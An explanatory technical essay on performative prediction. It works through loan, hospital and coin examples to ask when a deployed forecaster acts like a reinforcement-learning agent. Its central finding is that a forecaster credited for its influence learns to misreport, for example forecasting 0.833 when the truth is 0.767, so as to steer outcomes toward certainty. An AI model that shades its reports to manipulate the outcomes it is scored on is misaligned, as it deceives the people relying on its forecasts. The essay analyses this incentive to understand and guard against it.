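# When a Deployed Forecaster Should Be Treated as a Reinforcement-Learning Agent

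## How a forecast can change its own data, and what a reinforcement-learning agent is

Performative prediction is prediction in which the deployed forecast influences the outcome it is about, or the data that people later use to judge it. In the usual example, a bank uses a model to estimate each loan applicant's risk of default and charges the risky ones a higher interest rate, which makes it harder for them to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the idea into machine learning with this example. Suppose the model puts an applicant's risk at 10% and the resulting interest rate raises it to 13%. The repayment records then make the model look too optimistic. The bank retrains the model on those records, the new version forecasts a higher risk, the interest rate goes up again, and the next batch of records changes again.

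A learned forecaster in this position could be tracking a population of borrowers that its own forecasts keep changing. Or its training could have favoured forecasts that make borrowers predictable, because predictable borrowers lead to better scores. In that case it behaves like a reinforcement-learning agent, a system that learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The two cases can look the same from outside, since both involve a model, a stream of forecasts and a retraining schedule. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the forecasts, because a forecaster that gains from its influence can score best by reporting something other than the truth.

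A forecast can make the outcome it predicts less likely or more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One estimates the chance that a discharged patient will soon be back. A high estimate leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the predicted return doesn't happen. The other estimates the chance of death, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as forecast. A model can also change the behavior it bases its predictions on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that bank customers who know about the model may change their payment patterns in response, which spoils the correlations the model learned.

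### The distribution map, stability and optimality

Ordinary supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples and treats the data as fixed. Each example z pairs features x (such as an applicant's income) with an outcome y (default or repayment). The model's parameters θ are adjustable numbers, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on an example. Its risk on a data distribution Q, written Risk(θ, Q), is its average loss over examples from Q. Training looks for the θ with the lowest risk.

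Perdomo and colleagues keep all of this except the fixed Q. In its place they put a distribution map D(θ), a function that gives the distribution of features and outcomes resulting from the deployment of a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The map depends only on the model currently deployed, not on earlier ones, so the same model produces the same data whether the bank deploys it today or next year. This is a simplification, because a bank that drove off its safest customers last year starts this year with a different pool of customers. Later versions of the theory drop this assumption.

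On the right-hand side θ appears twice, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, conclude that there are two ways to be good at prediction. Writing φ for the model now in use, they split the performative risk of a replacement θ like this:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term outside the brackets is the loss under current conditions. A model lowers it by fitting the data better, which is learning in the usual sense. The bracketed term is the change in loss that comes from moving the data. A model can also lower its loss this way, by making the data easier to predict, which is called steering.

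Success can then mean two things. A model θₛ is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, and a model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all. With "argmin" for the value of θ that makes an expression smallest:

θₛ = argmin Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

θₒ = argmin Risk(θ, D(θ))

Stability is judged by varying θ while the data are held fixed, whereas optimality is judged by letting the data change with θ. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, and under suitable conditions repeated retraining converges to one. An optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one, but retraining may well change it. Stability is also far easier to check, because the bank can refit on the records it has and see whether another model has a lower loss on them. To certify optimality, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note,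 the bank would have to compare its model with every other model, each on the data that the other model would have produced, and it has none of those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data there never contradict the model, even when a different model would have a lower loss once deployed.

A single public forecast is stable if it is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct once people have heard it and acted on it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) argued that such a forecast exists for prices whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year. In his picture, any unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to its right edge has to cross the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

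If the response to a forecast jumps at some value, there may be no fixed point. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a Covid-19 forecast where policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always keeps infections low. Few infections then follow any forecast above one half and many follow any other forecast, so the forecaster cannot publish a correct one.

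### Proper scoring rules

Some ways of grading forecasts invite misreporting even when the forecast influences nothing. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described weather forecasters who hedged or played the system, because it was often easier to work out what a forecast would do to their score than to work out the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that gives them nothing to gain by it. For a yes-or-no event, with forecast probability f and an outcome y that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the usual modern form is

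(f − y)²

and lower is better. (Brier added up the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large.) If the event has true probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome, which remains however good the forecaster is. The other term penalizes reporting f when the true probability is p, and it is zero only when f = p. In Brier's worked example, it rains on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does best to forecast a 30% chance of rain every time, which scores 0.42 on the original scale. Forecasting 20% every time scores 0.44, and forecasting 0% every time scores 0.60.

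A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that its negative is the loss that developers use to train large language models, so the theory applies to these models as well as to weather forecasting.

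It assumes, though, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Most of the literature leaves this assumption unstated, but Boeken and colleagues found it spelled out in a 1956 paper by McCarthy. In the formula for the expected score, it means that p stays fixed as f changes. If p depends on f, the forecaster can also affect the variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½ and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecast that pushes the event towards certainty therefore reduces the variance part of its expected loss, and that reduction can outweigh the penalty for being wrong.

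### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues have an example small enough to work by hand. A coin carries a visible feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and its chance of heads is

p = ½ + μX + εθX

μ is the coin's natural bias, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The forecaster reports f = ½ + θX, can adjust only θ, and is scored by the squared loss (f − y)². In this example, μ = ε = 0.2 and the coin has X = +1.

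Before anyone publishes a forecast, the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Ordinary supervised learning on those flips gives a best fit of θ = μ = 0.2, so the forecast is 0.70. Publishing it raises the probability of heads to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.74.

For the stable forecast, hold the deployed θ fixed. The best fit to the flips it produces is μ + εθ, and a stable model has to reproduce itself, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives

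θₛ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25

The forecast is 0.75 and the coin lands heads with probability 0.75. Retraining gets there by way of 0.74 and 0.748.

For the optimal forecast, let p move with θ. Since X² = 1, the two parts of the expected score are

p(1 − p) = ¼ − (μ + εθ)²

(f − p)² = (θ − μ − εθ)²

and they add up to

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

The slope of this curve, −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, is zero at

θₒ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333

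The forecast is now 0.833, but the coin lands heads with probability only 0.767.

| Forecaster | θ | Forecast f | True chance p | Variance p(1 − p) | Penalty (f − p)² | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

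The forecast with the lowest loss is the least accurate of the three. Moving from 0.75 to 0.833 raises the inaccuracy term by 0.0044 but lowers the variance term by 0.0086, because the exaggerated forecast moves the coin a little further from even odds. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split, with the stable model as φ, the worse fit to present data raises the loss by 0.0069 and steering lowers it by 0.0111.

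So a forecaster that gets credit for its influence on this coin overstates the probability of heads. The direction of the error depends on the sign of ε. With ε = −0.2, a higher forecast makes heads less likely, as in the readmission case. The stable forecast is then 0.667, which matches the actual probability of heads. The optimal forecast is 0.643, but when it is published the coin lands heads with probability 0.671. The forecaster now understates, again because doing so makes the coin more lopsided.

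Oesterheld and colleagues proved that replacing squared loss with another strictly proper scoring rule does not remove the problem: for every such rule, there are cases with exactly one fixed point in which some other report has a higher expected score. They also proved that if the response is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, a fixed point short of certainty is almost never the best report. In 948 simulated problems with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring report was on average 0.100 from the true distribution, compared with 0.094 for the coin on the same measure. The simulations used random linear responses, which are a poor guide to how borrowers or markets behave, so these figures give only a sense of scale. For yes-or-no events with a known limit on the forecast's influence, one can design a proper rule that makes the gap as small as one likes, but the stakes then differ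 enormously across the probability range. No proper rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting instead of from labelled examples. It observes the state of its environment and acts. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five elements, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and R gives the reward for the transition. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

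A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The agent's goal, in the formulation of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), is a policy that maximises the expected discounted return:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is called myopic. An episode is the period over which the training procedure adds up rewards and credits them to the learner's outputs, and its length in steps is the horizon. If the horizon is one step, the problem is a bandit, or a contextual bandit if the agent sees a state before it acts. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains that an action in a bandit earns a reward but does not affect the next state.

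For the bank's forecaster, the state is the applicant's file, the action is the forecast, the policy is the model, and the reward is minus the Brier score, calculated once the loan has ended. We can treat each applicant as a separate bandit problem, or model a longer process in which today's forecasts also affect who applies next year. In the longer process, forecasts that drive away hard-to-predict customers raise later rewards, but the learner gets credit for this only if γ is above zero and next year falls within the same episode.

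Myopia alone does not make a forecaster honest, however. The coin is a one-step problem in which the forecast affects the flip used to score it. A bandit learner that tries different forecasts on live coins and keeps whichever scores best will, given enough flips, settle on 0.833. Perdomo and colleagues remark that any instance of performative prediction can be recast as a reinforcement-learning or bandit problem, so describing the problem in those terms does not by itself distinguish this forecaster from the one at 0.75.

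### Algorithm, objective and behaviour

Calling a forecaster a reinforcement-learning agent can be a claim about which algorithm updates the model, which objective that update improves, or what the trained system does. The coin example shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose an engineer runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm on an archive of flips from before anyone published a forecast, with the negative Brier score as the reward. The model's forecasts can't change the archived flips, so the best policy is to forecast 0.70, the same answer supervised learning would give. Although the algorithm comes from reinforcement learning, the objective doesn't reward the model for influencing outcomes.

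Suppose a firm uses no reinforcement learning. It fits three models to different data by ordinary supervised methods, and they happen to forecast 0.70, 0.75 and 0.833. It deploys each on its own batch of coins and keeps the one with the lowest loss. With enough flips it keeps the third, so the selection rewards influence although none of the three training runs did. The difference in loss between the last two models reaches two standard errors only after about 29,000 flips for each.

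An objective determines which outputs training would favour, but a given model may not have learned to produce them. A forecaster that trains on live coins may never try anything above 0.75, and so never learn that exaggerating improves its score. Conversely, a model may forecast 0.833 for a coin that lands heads 76.7% of the time simply because its small training sample had too many heads. The true optimum is a single number, θ = 1/3, in a model that cannot represent a plan or estimate its own influence. If someone cut the influence to zero, the best forecast would fall to 0.70, but this model would keep forecasting 0.833 until it was retrained.

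## The view that a retrained forecaster seeks consistency, not reward

Operators usually keep a deployed forecaster up to date by retraining it, as the bank does with each new batch of repayment records. There is a good case that this never produces an agent, however strongly the forecasts affect borrowers. Each refit treats the latest records as fixed and picks the model that would have done best on them. No step gives a model credit for having changed the records, so the process can only settle on a model that fits the data its own forecasts produce.

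### Repeated risk minimisation

Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version of this process repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the operator finds the best possible fit to the data that the current model produces:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

The search runs over θ, but the distribution contains the old model θₜ and stays put during the search.

For the coin with μ = ε = 0.2, retraining from the supervised fit gives

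0.20, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496, …

Each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable value of 0.25 fivefold, so the sequence converges to 0.25 rather than to 0.333, where the loss is lowest. Even if the operator starts at 0.333, retraining moves the value to 0.267, then 0.253, then 0.251.

Whether other problems behave as well as the coin depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model: if the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution moves by at most εd. (The second distance is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.) The number γ is the least curvature of the loss, and a high γ means a sharply defined best fit. The number β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that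 retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The proof tracks the distance between two models through one round of retraining. Suppose two banks deploy models that are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, their new best fits are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it. After k rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original one. For the coin, γ and β are equal, so the factor per round is 0.2.

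Developers rarely refit a large model to the exact minimum. In repeated gradient descent, the developer takes one small step to reduce the loss on the current data, deploys the result and collects new data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review proofs that this method reaches the same stable point under the same condition on ε, though more slowly, even if each step uses only one new data point.

### What the gradient leaves out

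Convergence to the stable point might look like a lucky feature of some well-behaved problems. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, gave a more general reason for it, which they later published with Oesterheld and Cooper. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters. When forecasts affect outcomes, there are two slopes it could follow:

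average of the slope: E[∇ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

slope of the average: ∇E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The gradient of a forecaster's score with respect to its parameters θ can either hold the data fixed or include an extra term for how changing θ changes the data. The two gradients are equal if the data don't depend on θ. Training on observed outcomes uses the first, because the training program receives each outcome as a recorded number and differentiates the forecast's score against that number. The program has no formula for how the number would have changed if the forecast had been different.

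The coin shows the size of the missing term. The slope of its performative risk is

2(θ − μ − εθ) − 2εθ

The first part is the slope with the flips held fixed, and the second comes from the forecast's influence on the flips. At the stable value of 0.25, the first part is zero and the second is −0.1. A higher θ would therefore lower the loss, but an ordinary update contains only the first part, so training leaves θ unchanged. At 0.333, the two parts are 0.133 and −0.133, which cancel, but ordinary training uses only the first and moves θ back down.

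Programmers have a name for this kind of omission. A stop-gradient is an instruction, available in the standard machine-learning libraries, to treat a quantity as a constant when computing an update. In the notation of Oesterheld and colleagues, S(p, q) is the expected score of forecast p when the true probabilities are q, f(p) gives the true probabilities once p is public, and ⊥ marks the stop-gradient. Ordinary training then improves

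S(p, ⊥f(p))

and a process that rewards influence improves S(p, f(p)). The world's response sits behind a stop-gradient although nobody had to write one into the code.

This view concerns the objective behind each update, which depends on how the update uses the outcome. A policy gradient, the standard reinforcement-learning estimate, follows the slope of the average score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a hyperparameter search that compares training methods by their accumulated score would favour methods without the stop-gradient. Even a model trained only with updates toward consistency might pursue some other objective on inputs unlike its training data.

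### Fixed points and regret

For a forecaster that can report any probabilities, consistency amounts to honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is a fixed point exactly when it is performatively stable. If the true probabilities after the announcement equal the forecast, no other report scores better against them, so the forecast is stable. Conversely, reporting the true probabilities is the only way to get the best expected score, so a stable forecast must equal them.

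The equivalence fails for models that can't give each case its own forecast. Suppose a bank's model has to give the same default risk to two equally large groups. With a forecast of f, the first group defaults with probability 0.08 + 0.1f and the second with probability 0.28 + 0.1f. Retraining under squared loss settles at f = 0.20, where the groups default at rates of 10% and 30%. The model is stable because no other single number fits the records better, but its forecast is wrong for every customer. Real models also share parameters across people, so stability guarantees only that the model fits the records as well as it can.

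Treutlein and Hudson extend the argument from training to what a trained model might compute. A model trained on historical records could learn much about the world, including how people react to forecasts. It would not learn to choose forecasts for their effects, because doing so never improved its score on records that were already complete. Treutlein and Hudson describe such a model as a game between two parts. One part sets the forecast to match the model's beliefs, and the other updates the beliefs to match what the forecast would bring about. The only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecasting part could move first and anticipate the other's reply, it would instead choose the performatively optimal report. On this account, a model can accurately predict the effects of its forecasts without exploiting them. This account is more speculative than the one about gradients because it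 rests on a guess about what a model learns from historical records. Treutlein and Hudson also concede that a model searching for a fixed point might optimise outcomes in the process.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved a version of the result for long runs of forecasts. It uses regret, the gap between the forecaster's total score and that of an expert who sees each forecast and knows how the world will respond to it, but doesn't know how the individual event will turn out. Both are scored on the outcomes that follow the forecaster's reports, so the expert does best by reporting the true probability. For well-behaved scores and responses, the forecaster's average regret goes to zero if and only if its average error does.

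On the coin, a forecaster that always reports 0.833 has a loss 0.0044 higher per flip than an expert who reports 0.767 on the same flips. Its regret therefore grows without limit, even though no other constant forecast would have a lower loss if it were the one influencing the coin. An honest forecaster, which reports 0.75, has no regret by this measure. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) instead measured regret against the loss that the performatively optimal model would have had on its own data. By that measure the forecaster at 0.833 has no regret, and the honest one falls behind by 0.0042 per flip. "No-regret learning" can therefore describe either forecaster, depending on whose data the comparison uses.

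### Retraining that does not settle

The convergence theorem needs all of its conditions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss has no curvature in θ. If θ starts slightly above zero, the outcomes are positive and the best refit is −1. The outcomes are then negative and the best refit is 1, so refitting alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

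They also simulated retraining a credit-scoring model on 18,357 real loan records with ten features. About 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of the features (their use of existing credit, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans) to lower the risk the model assigned them. Applicants changed these features more when the model gave the features more weight and when ε was larger, but their actual chance of default stayed the same. For small ε, the repeatedly refitted model converged within a few rounds. For large ε it diverged, and in a version with two features the models swung back and forth.

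The paper's conditions for convergence were stricter than this experiment required. Only one of the strengths tested, ε = 0.01, met the condition for full refitting, and none met the stricter condition for gradient steps, yet gradient steps converged too when ε was small. It is unclear how far this carries over to a real bank, because a formula determined how the borrowers responded, although the borrowers themselves were real.

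Finding a stable model can be hard whatever algorithm is used. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. They think that problem is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. The result holds for squared loss and a response that is linear in the parameters. They also proved, without any unproven assumption, that refitting methods need exponentially many refits in the worst case.

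Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by having the operator keep all the models that training has produced and pick one at random for each use. This mixture becomes stable if the learning algorithm's average loss is, in the long run, no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Stable here means that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. For bounded losses, the result requires no assumption about how people respond. Gradient descent on a convex loss qualifies, and its shortfall after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T or faster. Retraining on all past data also qualifies if the loss has enough curvature.

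The result covers cases where the outcome jumps as the prediction changes, which matter in practice. For example, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the students' actual chance jumps at that cutoff.

The mixture guarantees less than it seems to, as shown by the Covid-19 example, where only a forecast above one half prevents the outbreak. An operator who retrains on the latest outcome alone will forecast 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever. If the operator retrains on all past outcomes, the forecasts run

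0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, …

and close in on one half. Outbreaks follow every other forecast, so in the long run no constant forecast would have done better on the same outcomes. But each forecast is off by about half: the outbreak is certain after a forecast of ½ and impossible after ⅗. The expert in Oesterheld and colleagues' comparison would report 1 or 0 each time and never lose a point. Besides, one half is the performatively optimal forecast in this case, so a reward-seeking forecaster would publish nearly the same numbers.

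*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) tries to reduce the number of models an operator must release to reach a stable mixture, which matters when every release affects real borrowers. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for stable policies when the environment responds to the policy in use, and treats performative optimality as a stronger and more specialised target. So even a reinforcement-learning algorithm can aim for consistency with an environment it has changed.

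Most of these guarantees don't cover large neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. This weakens the claim that retraining will converge. But the claim about the gradient holds for any differentiable model, so ordinary updates still give a network no credit for its influence, even if it never converges.

### Learning from people who have already reacted

A retrained forecaster can also look consistent on the people its operator tests it on and be wrong about everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that learn from a sample of people who react to the forecasts, such as the test users of a navigation app in San Francisco. They prove limits on how much worse such a model can do in the wider population, which may react differently. In the worst case, the test users follow the forecasts and make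 them come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite. The operator would then see the model's loss fall in testing and rise after release, even though nothing in the process rewarded the model for influencing people.

Rodemann and colleagues' limits get looser as more of the sample reacts. They illustrate this with German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. A model forecasts who will stay unemployed, and job centres use such forecasts to assign training courses. Within 14 days, 1,816 of the people, or 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature. The model's loss in the population could then exceed its loss in the sample by up to 0.30, with 95% confidence. That is a large gap, given that forecasting 50% for everybody gives a loss of 0.69. Ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01 of the 0.30, and people's reactions account for 0.29.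 The 0.30 is an upper limit, not a measured error, and Rodemann and colleagues stress that a real application would need records of past forecasts, which are usually unavailable.

They also found that the guarantee is tightest for the first model, which the operator fits before anyone has reacted, and looser for models retrained on a sample that has reacted. The later rounds are still useful because they let the operator estimate how many people in the wider population will react.

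### Large effects without a reward for them

A forecaster can satisfy the convergence condition and still transform the thing it forecasts. Suppose a newspaper's model predicts bank runs and savers read the predictions. The chance of a run is 8% when the forecast is zero, and each percentage point of forecast adds 0.9 points to it. The model starts at 8%, and each refit moves the forecast to the rate at which runs followed the previous one:

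8%, 15.2%, 21.7%, 27.5%, …

After twenty refits the forecast is 71%, and it levels off at 80%, where it is correct.

The model's loss shows that retraining was not optimizing its score. The expected squared loss starts at 0.134, climbs to 0.251 when the forecast passes 46%, and ends at 0.160, which is worse than at the start. A forecaster rewarded for lowering its loss by influencing the outcome would forecast a run with certainty, which would raise the chance of a run to 98% and reduce the loss to 0.020. Perdomo and colleagues proved that performative risk can have this humped shape even where retraining is sure to converge. Repeatedly fitting the model to its latest data also raised the savers' risk from 8% to 80%.

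When the influence is weak, the two kinds of forecaster are much harder to tell apart. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, for losses with enough curvature, the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most a constant times ε. Reducing the coin's ε from 0.2 to 0.02 shrinks the gap between the stable and optimal values of θ from 0.083 to 0.004. Detecting the larger gap takes 29,000 flips, so nobody would find the smaller gap by watching forecasts and outcomes. An auditor would have to look at how the operator trained the model.

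## The view that it is a reinforcement-learning problem

Ordinary retraining leaves out a term of the gradient that an operator may well want to include. A bank bears the losses its model makes after deployment, including those that result from the deployment's effect on borrowers. If the aim is to reduce those losses, then issuing a forecast is an action and the resulting score is a reward. On this view, the forecaster faces a reinforcement-learning problem from the day the bank deploys it, however the bank trained it.

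### Reductions in both directions

Perdomo and colleagues' recasting of performative prediction as a reinforcement-learning or bandit problem can apply at two levels. Kehrenberg and colleagues work at the level of deployments. Each action is the release of a whole model θ, the distribution map determines what data follow, and the reward is the negative of the performative risk. Because the map has no memory, one release does not affect the next, so the problem is closer to a bandit with a continuous range of options than to a full Markov decision process. At the other level, each forecast is an action, as in the bank example.

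If the actions are whole models, the decision-maker is the person or program that picks which model to release. The model itself is the policy only if the actions are single forecasts. A bank can therefore face a bandit problem in choosing which model to release, even if the model does nothing that resembles seeking a reward.

Perdomo and colleagues also describe the opposite reduction, from reinforcement learning to performative prediction. A policy with parameters θ determines which states an agent visits and which actions it takes there, so it shapes the agent's data just as a deployed forecaster shapes its own. If the loss is minus the return, the performatively optimal θ is the policy with the highest expected return, which is the usual goal of reinforcement learning. Repeated refitting is then a form of off-policy learning, in which the agent collects a batch of data with one policy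 and finds offline the policy that would be best for that batch.

Perdomo and colleagues did not recommend translating everything into reinforcement learning, because the general framework discards structure that makes performative prediction tractable. But the translation does include the operator's influence in the objective.

### The gradient with both terms

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split into learning and steering compares two models some distance apart. Shrinking that distance to nothing gives a gradient with the same two parts. Write p(z; θ) for the probability of data point z once θ is deployed. The performative risk is then

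PR(θ) = Σ p(z; θ) ℓ(z; θ)

summed over all possible data points. Since θ appears in both factors, the product rule gives

∇PR(θ) = Σ p(z; θ) ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ)

The first sum is the ordinary loss gradient, with the data held fixed. The second is the steering term, which weights the loss on each data point by how fast its probability changes. Because ∇p = p∇log p, both sums are averages over the data that the deployed model produces:

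∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)]

For the coin at θ = 0.25, the ordinary term is zero and the steering term, which retraining leaves out, is −0.10. The forecaster's loss is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 on heads and 0.75² = 0.5625 on tails. Raising θ slightly moves probability from tails to heads at a rate of 0.2, so the steering term is 0.2 × (0.0625 − 0.5625) = −0.10. A learner that follows the full gradient therefore raises θ to 0.333.

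How much a forecaster can gain from steering depends on its reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this reach by performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause through any available action. Under suitable conditions, the performative risk of a model that merely fits current data exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times this power. A firm without performative power can learn but not steer, much as a small seller has to take the market price. In a simple model of competition, even with only two firms, neither has performative power if their services are interchangeable. The incentive to steer is therefore a bigger concern for a dominant credit bureau than for one lender among many.

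### How a learner picks up the steering term

An operator seldom has a formula for p(z; θ), but a program can learn by trial and error without one. In a policy-gradient method, the program draws each forecast at random from around its current best guess, publishes it, waits for the outcome and makes high-scoring forecasts more likely. Because the score already reflects the world's response to the forecast, the program only has to differentiate the probabilities of its own random draws, which it knows.

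Q-learning over forecasts does the same by keeping a running estimate of the score each forecast earns. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that these estimates approach S(p, f(p)), the expected score with the forecast's influence included, so the forecast with the highest estimate is performatively optimal.

In the table below, the recorded flips all come from a coin with a published forecast of 0.75. The live flips in each row come from coins with that row's published forecast.

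| Forecast | Loss on recorded flips | Chance of heads on live flips | Loss on live flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.1900 | 0.74 | 0.1940 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 0.80 | 0.1900 | 0.76 | 0.1840 |
| 0.85 | 0.1975 | 0.77 | 0.1835 |
| 0.90 | 0.2100 | 0.78 | 0.1860 |

Under the same scoring rule, refitting on the records gives a forecast of 0.75, while Q-learning restricted to these five forecasts gives 0.85, the closest of the five to the true optimum of 0.833.

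A learner can also pursue the optimum without a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) estimated the performative gradient directly, assuming that the data came from a mixture of bell curves whose centres move with the deployed model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner place this approach among methods that test small changes to the current model and use the differences in the results to find a direction of improvement.

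In the coin example, heads come up 74% of the time when the model is released at θ = 0.20 and 75% of the time at θ = 0.25. Dividing the 0.01 change in frequency by the 0.05 change in θ gives the strength of influence, ε = 0.2, from which the operator can calculate the steering term. The operator needs about 15,000 flips at each setting for a difference of one percentage point to reach two standard errors. After that, plain gradient descent leads to θ = 0.333. If the loss curve had more than one minimum, descent might stop at one that isn't the lowest.

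Bandit methods search more widely. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) used the fact that an operator observes the whole batch of outcomes, whereas an ordinary bandit learner observes only a reward. After releasing θ, the operator can work out the loss of any other model θ′ on the same data. The one unknown is how the data would move if θ′ were released, and that changes the loss by at most

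Lε‖θ′ − θ‖

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the coin, L is at most 1. Suppose the operator has released the forecast of 0.75, with a loss of 0.1875, and knows that ε is 0.2. A forecast of 0.50 would have a loss of 0.25 on those flips, and the shift could lower it by at most 0.05. The operator can rule that forecast out without ever publishing it.

Even so, the search gets slow for large models. After T releases, the total excess loss over the performative optimum grows, apart from logarithmic factors, no faster than

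√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

The number d measures how hard the search is and can be as high as the number of parameters. The exponent on T is ⅔ when d = 1 and 0.99 when d = 100. At 0.99, the guaranteed loss per release barely falls as T grows.

### What a proper scoring rule pays for

For probability forecasts, the two terms show why honesty is so rarely the best policy. Oesterheld and colleagues derived the gradient for any smooth proper scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event, let G(f) be the expected score of a forecast f that is correct, and let r(f) be the true probability once f is public. The slope of the expected score is then

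G″(f) · (r(f) − f) + G′(f) · r′(f)

The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth and vanishes at a fixed point. The second rewards the forecaster for influencing the outcome. Under the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, G(f) = −f(1 − f), and the slope at a fixed point is (2f − 1)r′(f). This is zero only if the forecast is one half or has no influence there. At any other fixed point, the forecaster gains by shifting its forecast slightly in the direction that makes the outcome more certain.

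Setting the whole slope to zero gives the size of the misreport at an optimum strictly between 0 and 1:

f − r(f) = r′(f) · G′(f)/G″(f)

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is r′(f)(f − ½). If each percentage-point change in the forecast changes the event's probability by 0.2 points, the error can't exceed 10 points. The coin's optimal forecast is off by 6.7 points.

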